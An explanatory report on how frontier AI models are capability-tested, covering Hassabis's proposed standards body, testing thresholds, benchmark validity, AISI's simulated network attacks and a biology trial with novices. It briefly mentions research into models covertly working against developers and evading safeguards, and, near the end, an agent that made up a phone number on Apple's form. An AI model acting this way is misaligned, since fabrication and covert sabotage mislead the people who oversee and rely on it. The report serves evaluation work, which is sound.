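# Testing the Capabilities of Frontier AI Models: Adaptable Methods, Common Standards and Who Sets Them

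## What frontier capability testing is, and the call for a common testing body

Frontier capability testing measures what the most advanced AI models can do, especially in fields where skill could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or working with dangerous pathogens. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers test their own models before release. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test them, as do a few independent organisations.

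These testers do not share a common method, and a developer often cannot tell how its rivals test. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a remedy in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*: a US-led standards body that would write one set of tests for every frontier developer.

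### What a capability test measures

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a website. She sets up a small web server on an isolated machine, plants a flaw in its login page and hides a file on the disk containing a long random string of letters. She gives the model a command line and the server's address, and asks for the string. If the model returns the right letters, it has almost certainly found and used the flaw, because the string is too long to guess. A short program can check the answer. If she sets up fifty such servers, each with a different flaw, the model's score is the share it breaks into.

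That is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. The same server could be used for two other kinds of test. In a test of safeguards, the tester poses as an ordinary customer, asks the finished product to break in, and sees whether its refusals and filters stop her. A product that refuses every time may still contain a very capable model. In a test of tendencies, she gives the model an innocent job, such as tidying the login page, and watches whether it goes through the private files uninvited. A model that leaves the files alone might still be able to break into all fifty servers on request.

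People easily confuse the three because the same organisations often do all of them. Late in 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions (a tendency) and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this (a safeguard). METR will look at alignment and monitoring, Goodfire at models during training, and Transluce at gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is to measure how capable the model is at cyber attack or biology.

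The fifty servers and the scoring rule together make a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers run the same way on many models. If the tester keeps the servers away from developers, so that nobody can train or tune a model on them, they form a held-out test. The harness is the software around the model that gives it the command line, manages its memory of what it has tried, and records its answers. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, tuning and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability.

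Harness and elicitation can change a score substantially. The same model might break into five servers if it gets ten minutes and forgets its failed attempts, but thirty if it has a day and a good memory. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and tools, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

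A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or an authority must act. OpenAI, for instance, wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of thresholds. It suggests measuring the level partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back if a later test goes badly, so testing before release matters more.

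### Hassabis's proposal as a testing procedure

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had used an export-control order to freeze the most powerful models of Anthropic, another leading developer. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules or protocol, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis told Axios that the affair was "a bit of a wake-up call".

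Hassabis wrote as chief executive of Google DeepMind, whose models the new body would test. Pichai and Hassabis later told staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory. According to The National, Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work day to day in August 2026, and it still gave his title as chair in December. He now has more time for policy, but he is still a senior figure at a company whose models the body would test.

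The essay sets out a fairly definite testing procedure, though most of its readers took it as a proposal about who should regulate AI. The procedure starts with a choice of benchmarks. The standards body would set thresholds on them, and a model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Models below the thresholds, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

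Developers of frontier models would then share each new model with the body for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would therefore get at most 30 days for its review, and Hassabis proposes no minimum.

Hassabis wants the review to include rigorous evaluation of capabilities in cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains, with federal agencies and the US national laboratories joining in where national security is at stake. It would also test for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and for signs of deception, and check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that models produce reasoning people can read. Only the evaluations in the high-risk domains are clearly capability tests. The tests for bypassing guardrails and for deception mostly concern what a model tends to do, and watermarking is a developer practice. Hassabis does not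 explain how a single verdict would combine all of these.

The body would revise its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace any that were outdated or saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high on it to be told apart. The body would consult the frontier developers about the tests at first, then build up the technical staff to write held-out tests independently of them. Hassabis gives overfitting as the reason. A developer that knows the tasks can tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good at the capability they are meant to measure.

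In the last stage, once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy it in the US market. After release, developers would also work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities. Hassabis gives no pass mark and does not say who would decide that the protocol had met that standard, so his description could fit either a weak test or a strong one. The only pressure he proposes on foreign developers is access to the US market. Both TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubt that this would bring Chinese laboratories to an American tester.

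Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, modelled on the one that regulates Wall Street brokers, and hoped to have it working before the end of the year. TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed his essay within a day or so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

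Since then the companies have acted before the government. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, who described a body without government oversight and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The laboratories had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

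This version keeps the threshold for assessment from Hassabis's essay, but it is uncertain how much of the rest of his procedure would remain. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. Its planners had not yet agreed whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's existing testing centre.

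### Dynamic, adaptable and rigorous

Hassabis asks for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing. Nobody would ask for testing that lacked these qualities, so the words are of little use until someone turns them into requirements an outsider could check.

Here, "dynamic" means that the tests change as the models change. If models have learned to break into all the easy servers, the tester builds harder ones. An outsider can check this by asking when the tests were last revised and what the rule is for retiring a task. Hassabis tentatively suggests quarterly revisions and gives saturation as the reason to retire a test, but he doesn't specify how high scores must be for a test to count as saturated.

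The word "adaptable" is better reserved for a programme that can take on new risks. Testing a model against harder servers doesn't show whether it can help make a pathogen. Hassabis thinks that cyber risk has already arrived, that biological and nuclear risks may soon follow, and that the control of self-improving systems lies further off, along with problems nobody has yet identified. We can judge a programme's adaptability by whether it has a process for adding a test when a new danger is recognised, and by how many months that takes. The essay describes no such process, only the aim of adapting to the biggest risks "as they are identified".

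"Rigorous" means at least that a second team with the same model, tasks and harness should get the same score, within a margin the first team has published. That margin can be wide. Suppose a model breaks into 30 of 50 servers, a score of 60%. If the servers are treated as a random sample of those the tester might have built, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points either way. The model's true rate could plausibly be anything from 46% to 74%.

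Dynamic testing makes this harder. For example, the tester might run Model A on fifty servers in January. In April she might retire twenty that have become too easy, add twenty harder ones, and run the newer Model B. Any revised test can produce this pattern.

| | Model A, January | Model B, April |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy servers, retired in April | 20 cracked | not run |
| 30 servers in both versions | 10 cracked | 18 cracked |
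| 20 harder servers, new in April | not run | 6 cracked |
| Total | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Model B looks weaker by 12 points, but on the thirty servers that both models faced, it scored 60% against the other model's 33%. A legal danger threshold of 50% would have flagged the model that did worse on the shared servers and missed the one that did better. The 27-point gap on those servers is only slightly larger than its 95% margin of error, which is about 24 points if the two runs are treated as independent. With quarterly revisions, developers that released models four months apart would ordinarily face different versions of the test.

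The same problem is worse for new risks, because the first test in a new field has no earlier scores. Testers can produce some by running older models on it, if they can still obtain them. They may also have no settled method to follow. Ziosi and colleagues find a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks, and note that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and address narrow systems. An adaptable programme adds tests quickly, so it will often add them before anyone knows how well they measure the danger.

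Freezing the tests would not keep them rigorous, though. On a saturated benchmark, every top model scores close to 100%, so another team can reproduce the scores without learning which model is more dangerous. Held-out tests keep the tasks from developers, but their secrecy also prevents outside scientists from repeating the measurement. A testing programme therefore has to work out how much it can change its tests while its scores still mean the same thing from one version to the next.

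Revising the tests is only one of the jobs that a testing programme has to do. In rough order, it must:

1. decide which models to test, since everything else costs staff and computing time;
2. choose the abilities that matter and build tasks that measure them;
3. plan how to replace those tasks without losing the link to earlier scores;
4. run each model with a harness and elicitation good enough that a low score reflects low ability;
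5. secure enough access to the model, and contain the test so that it does no damage itself;
6. turn the scores into a decision about release;
7. write the method down closely enough that every developer faces the same one;
8. settle its legal standing, its treatment of open-weight models and the membership of the board that controls the tests.

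## Deciding which models must be tested

A testing body needs a rule for deciding which models are worth the cost of a serious test. The rules in use or on offer look at one or more of four things: the computation that went into training, the developer's revenue, the model's ability in one dangerous field, and its score on a set of general benchmarks. (The US government's Executive Order 14409 has its own category, "covered frontier models".)

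According to AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025), the state's law on frontier developers, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how hard it is to determine whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Rules based on compute or revenue meet these criteria fairly well. Rules based on test scores meet them less well, but of the candidates, only test scores measure what a model can do.

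| Criterion | What someone must measure | When the answer is available | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training, as a forecast | Efficiently trained models, and models that gain from long reasoning in use | Large models of an older generation |
| Developer revenue | Last year's gross income | Before training | Models from firms with plenty of capital and few sales | Weak models from rich firms, if revenue alone sets the line |
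| Ability in one dangerous field | Scores on, say, biology or hacking tasks | After training, with hints during it | Models dangerous in some other field | Models that know the textbook but can't do the work |
| Composite benchmark score | Scores on many general tasks | After training | Specialists of modest general ability | Good generalists with no dangerous skill |

### Compute and revenue

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (European Commission text of July 2026), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

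Developers can estimate the number of operations used in training from either the hardware or the model. For example, 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in about nine and a half months. To estimate from the model, developers can use the fact that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration.

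The two laws also differ in what they count. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the Act's threshold, includes pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used one large model to write the training text for another could therefore get different totals under the two laws.

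The main advantage of using compute is that a regulator can learn of a model before it exists. Developers have to book their chips in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that they typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross the threshold. An earlier paper with the same title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argued on such grounds for using compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but acknowledged that it was an imperfect proxy for risk.

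Compute has since become a weaker proxy. As expected, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the models just under a fixed line become more capable every year. The larger change is that more of the gains now come after pre-training, when developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve particular skills, often at modest cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have predicted a year earlier. Both laws include those operations, but an operation spent on practising code may add far more hacking skill than one spent on reading the web, and both count equally towards the total. Even before this shift, compute predicted average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task, which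 is what matters to a tester worried about cyber attacks.

The training compute total doesn't include computation done when a model is used. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better when they have more time. If one customer lets a model work on a problem for ten seconds and another lets the same model work for ten hours, the second has a much more capable system, even though the training compute is identical.

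The compute threshold also covers too many models. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower threshold included older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and overseeing them would use up the regulator's capacity. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

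Outsiders often can't check the figure either. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for public estimates of training compute for 62 selected models and found none for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. An authority that can demand the developer's records is better placed to check the figure, but a voluntary standards body might not be.

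Revenue is easier to verify, and it measures the company instead of the model. SB 53 uses it as a second threshold, after compute. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Legislators first set the figure at $100 million and raised it to address objections to the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

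A revenue threshold spares small firms a burden they might struggle to carry. But revenue is hard to defend as a measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. In SB 53's findings, the legislators warned that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and called for further legislation. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who pays for testing or how much paperwork a firm must file, but not which models to test.

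### Measuring ability directly

An alternative is to ask whether the model is good at something dangerous, but a thorough answer requires the same tests that the rule is meant to limit. To avoid this problem, developers start with quick comparisons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large AI developers, describes a first step that is often a comparison between a new model and one already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release, it may need no deeper biological testing.

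Developers can gather some evidence during training, for example by measuring perplexity on scientific text before the model can follow instructions well enough to take a test. But early results do not reflect abilities added later by fine-tuning, and benchmark questions are only indirectly related to real harm. A model that answers virology questions well might be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, while a new ability to interpret video of laboratory work might justify a close look at a model even if its general scores are mediocre.

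A composite score is meant to avoid choosing the field in advance. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) develops one for the European Commission using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted mix of scores along which models differ most. Its worked example combines four benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval).

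The science questions carry the most weight, at 3.27, followed by general knowledge at 2.60, mathematics at 2.30 and programming at 1.98. To get a model's overall score, the tester writes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

A regulator would choose a reference model and cover every model that scores at least as well. One possible reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. To save money, models scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded before the remaining tests.

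The formula needs replacing whenever its benchmarks saturate. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had, and they proposed revising the whole procedure every six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is meant to survive such replacements. It puts 41 benchmarks on one scale by using models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same number line. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form:

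expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. Epoch starts with the scores and finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce them. A model that scored 73% on this benchmark and 27% on another with the same slope and a difficulty of 160 would get an index value of 150.

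The size of a point is arbitrary. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fifteen points is therefore three-quarters of the gap between those two models.

Using the index as a legal criterion would let a standards body retire an old benchmark without moving the threshold. But Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so a model near the threshold could cross it without being retested. That is acceptable in a research tool but not in a law, so the standards body would have to freeze the calculation on the day it classified a model. Epoch AI itself calls the method an early attempt and wants better infrastructure for making scores comparable.

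A single index value can also hide a model's specialist skills, since a model with a middling value could still be excellent at finding software flaws. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the scale into four skills, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. A study of safety benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, allows for specialist models by recommending expensive tests both for models above a general capability threshold and for models intended for high-risk fields, whatever their general score.

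I would expect no single criterion to do the whole job.

The body can use a compute forecast to learn that a large model is coming, a composite score to sort finished models with little effort, and a few short tests in dangerous fields to identify specialized models.

### Fixed and moving lines

Whichever score it uses, the body must decide whether the threshold for testing should change as models improve. Suppose the leading model scores 160 on Epoch's index, the frontier rises about 15 points a year (roughly its recent pace), and the best open-weight models trail by about four months, or 5 points. The body could fix the threshold at today's frontier of 160, or keep it 10 points below whichever model leads.

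| | Today | In 4 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 160 | 165 | 175 |
| Best open-weight model | 155 | 160 | 170 |
| Fixed line | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Line 10 points below the leader | 150 | 155 | 165 |

The fixed threshold covers only the leading model at first. Open-weight models reach it in four months, and after a year it covers every new model less than a year behind the frontier. That could be dozens of models, many of them from small firms.

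The moving line keeps the number of models to test manageable, but it eventually exempts models as capable as those it once covered. A developer that releases a model scoring 157 today must submit it for testing. A developer that releases an equally capable model in a year need not, because the line will have risen to 165, even though that model could help an attacker just as much.

Erben and colleagues say the choice depends on whether the regulator wants to see what is coming or to catch every model at a given level of ability. For the first purpose, they suggest a compute threshold that moves with the largest known training runs, perhaps set at a tenth of their size, with the aim of covering the top 10 to 20 models. The AI Act is closer to this approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore expect some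 models to lose the classification as the threshold rises. Hassabis leaves open whether a level of danger that once required testing would ever stop requiring it.

The best argument for letting it lapse is that society adapts. Software firms may have patched the flaws that a 157-point model can find, perhaps with the help of better models. But a higher score for the leading model isn't evidence that society has adapted to every danger. A new model doesn't make people less susceptible to a pathogen, for example, so adaptation has to be shown separately for each danger.

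A body could therefore use the moving line to decide which models are tested most fully, and keep fixed lines for dangerous abilities. Models above a fixed line but well behind the leading model could instead get the Frontier Model Forum's less demanding comparison with an earlier model. That comparison is reassuring only if the earlier model was safe without safeguards, or if the new one will have the same safeguards.

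### Errors near the line

Small differences in benchmark scores can decide whether a model must be tested. Under the formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues, a model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 78% on HumanEval gets about 0.97, which is below the threshold for testing. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond would raise the result to about 1.00 and put the model over the threshold.

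The Epoch index has the same problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each benchmark as an instrument whose precision depends on its difficulty, its slope and the random scatter of its scores. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, the score of a model near 140 rises by about 2.5 percentage points for each index point, so a chance error of 5 percentage points in the score becomes an error of 2 index points. Near 160, the score rises more slowly, and the same chance error becomes nearly 5 index points. Combining benchmarks reduces the error but does not remove it.

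Suppose a model is truly 1 point above the line and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The model will fall below the line if measurement error lowers its result by more than 1 point, which is half a standard error. If errors are normally distributed, about 31% of such models would go untested.

The simplest remedy is to add a margin below the official line. If the body starts reviewing models 3.3 points below the line, it misses only 5% of those exactly on the line and under 2% of those 1 point above it. With scores rising 15 points a year, the margin also brings in models up to two and a half months further behind the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this kind of trade-off because it considers missing a harmful capability worse than running an unnecessary test.

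A second measurement is of limited help. Averaging two independent measurements cuts the standard error to 1.4 points, but the model is still missed 24% of the time. If the body covers any model that exceeds the line in either measurement, the chance of missing it drops to about 10%, but a model truly 1 point below the line is then covered 52% of the time. Neither calculation holds if both measurements share a fault, such as a poor harness.

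A provisional designation puts the burden on the developer while the doubt lasts. *Article 52* of the AI Act is similar. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficient. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months to request a reassessment. For a model that is merely close to a benchmark line, a wait of a few weeks should be enough, because the body only needs to run more tests.

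### Prestige and burden

All of this assumes that developers try to score well. Hassabis expects them to, because being a "Frontier Lab" would carry significant prestige and any organisation could earn the title by building a good enough model. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly argue that a developer that deliberately lowers its scores also tells customers that its product is poor.

This is plausible for the leaders, who make money by advertising their models' ability and could hardly hide it. It is much less plausible near the line, where the classification is in doubt. A developer that scores 1 point above the line becomes the weakest member of the frontier group and may have to wait 30 days for a review, while one that scores 1 point below can immediately release a product that customers would find almost indistinguishable. Prestige could also distort scores upwards, if a start-up trained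 its model on the test tasks to be classed as frontier. That would waste the body's time, but it is less dangerous than missing a frontier model.

A developer may also be able to advertise a score obtained with generous tools and computing time while submitting a lower one for classification. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prescribe the test procedure in detail, forbid training on the test tasks to raise or lower the score, and use the regulator's own result if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same methods. They also suggest hidden test sets and rely partly on whistleblowers. The body could add a simpler rule that a model is covered if its developer advertises a score above the line.

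## Choosing what to measure and building the tasks

"Cyber attack" and "biological weapons" are too broad to score a model on, because each covers many different harms. Testers therefore work out how one particular harm would come about and look for a part of it that they can safely reproduce.

### From a feared harm to a task

A threat model describes how a harm would come about. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually write theirs with experts in the field, drawing on past cases and projections of what models will be able to do. To be useful for designing a test, a threat model has to specify who would do the harm, what steps they would need to take and which step is hardest for them. The tester then chooses a task that represents the hardest step and a human performance to compare with the AI model's.

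Suppose the fear is that criminals will use a model to steal a company's customer records. An intelligence agency could do this already, so the tester considers a small gang with ordinary technical skills. The gang has to survey the company's network, break into a first machine, steal passwords, use them to move to other machines, find the database and copy it out. Security experts might judge that the gang could manage most of these steps separately but would rarely complete them all in an unfamiliar network. In that case, the right test is a simulated network that the model has to cross from end to end. If the experts judged instead that the gang would always fail at the first break-in, the tester could use the fifty servers described earlier, which are much cheaper.

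Testers often use time to compare models with humans. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, rates each of its shorter cyber tasks by how long an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used estimates for the rest. AISI has only a few timings for the six tasks that take eight hours or more.

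The choice of people to compare the AI with matters too. At a hacking contest held by the company Hack The Box in 2026, the best human team beat the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. This result offers little reassurance if the threat is a small gang, because such a gang would also have lost to the best human team.

A mistake anywhere in this chain can make the test misleading. If the experts pick the wrong step as the hardest, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, even if neither would pass the test alone.

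### Whether the task measures what its name claims

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the tester calls the score on her fifty servers "hacking ability". Every server has a planted flaw, and the model is given this information. A real attacker has to work out which machines are worth attacking, and most of them may have no flaw to exploit. A model could therefore break into all fifty servers but waste days attacking secure machines on a real network.

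*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers that defined the ability they were testing, almost half used a contested definition.

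Sometimes the problem is how the tasks were chosen. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it is not direct evidence about the cyber and biology tests that governments run today. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, also acknowledges that benchmark validity is often not assessed enough.

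Testers can check validity partly by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes doing this with latent factor models, which estimate an ability that nobody can observe directly from the scores that depend on it. In the simplest version:

score on a benchmark = weight × ability + error

The weight measures how strongly that benchmark depends on the ability. If two benchmarks both measure hacking, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also be distinguishable from scores on a law exam, for example (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is harder to show because a newer and larger model will usually be better at both hacking and law.

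Agreement between benchmarks is also limited evidence. If every hacking benchmark leaves out the security staff who would respond to an attack, the benchmarks can agree perfectly and still be poor predictors of what would happen at a company that has such staff. Finding that out requires a more realistic test.

### Five kinds of test

More realistic tests generally cost more and are harder to repeat. The table compares five kinds of test. Here, an agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps with little or no human help.

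| Kind of test | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Low, and a program can usually mark them | Low, since they test knowledge more than action | High |
| Automated agent tasks | Low to moderate | Moderate: real tools, but one isolated problem | High with the same harness |
| Simulated networks | High to build, moderate to run | Fairly high: many linked steps, but often no defenders | Good, though attempts vary |
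| Controlled trials with people | Very high | High for human use of a model, though the organisers supply the equipment | Low, since people, models and habits change |
| Open-world evaluations | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars | High: often live services and real users | Very low |

These differences affect which tests fit into Hassabis's 30-day review. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish comparisons on automated benchmarks within days, and that targeted tests of a hard step take a few days to a couple of weeks. Tests on a simulated network also fit into 30 days if the network already exists. Trials with human participants usually do not, and the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, instead of before every release.

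Trials are difficult to standardise as well. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run them. The solutions it documents include shared libraries of tasks and test infrastructure with numbered versions, so that a later team can tell exactly what an earlier one used.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", is close to the test needed for the gang threat model. The model has to go from first surveying a corporate network to taking it over completely in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so that a model gets credit for partial progress, and that the agent gets a standard set of hacking tools.

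In April 2026 AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on the network ten times, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18.

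In May AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error on these rates, but the results show that all three models could complete the attack.

Over 32 steps, small gains in reliability can make a large difference. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). It would need about 96% reliability per step to complete 30%, and about 98% to complete 60%. A real agent can retry a failed step, so these figures are only a guide, but they help explain how a model can do well on single tasks and still fail at a whole attack.

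AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections and failed to complete it. As AISI points out, this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. This is a problem of construct validity, since the score reflected a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure. The newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

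Both networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems. AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and plans to add active defenders to future tests.

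### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, evaluators can't yet test a model by having it carry out an attack by itself in a simulation, because much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

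The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

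This null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved far harder. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so even by this analysis,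 access could have lowered success or raised it substantially.

### An agent publishes an app

The tasks in these tests still have a clear measure of success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for also giving agents a few long, messy, real tasks and reading the logs closely. People can step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, as long as they record what they did.

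In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy because the experiment was meant to test whether the agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's reviewers.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on development and submission. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash. The other intervention was needed because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it.

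The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help, which a pass mark would not have recorded. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

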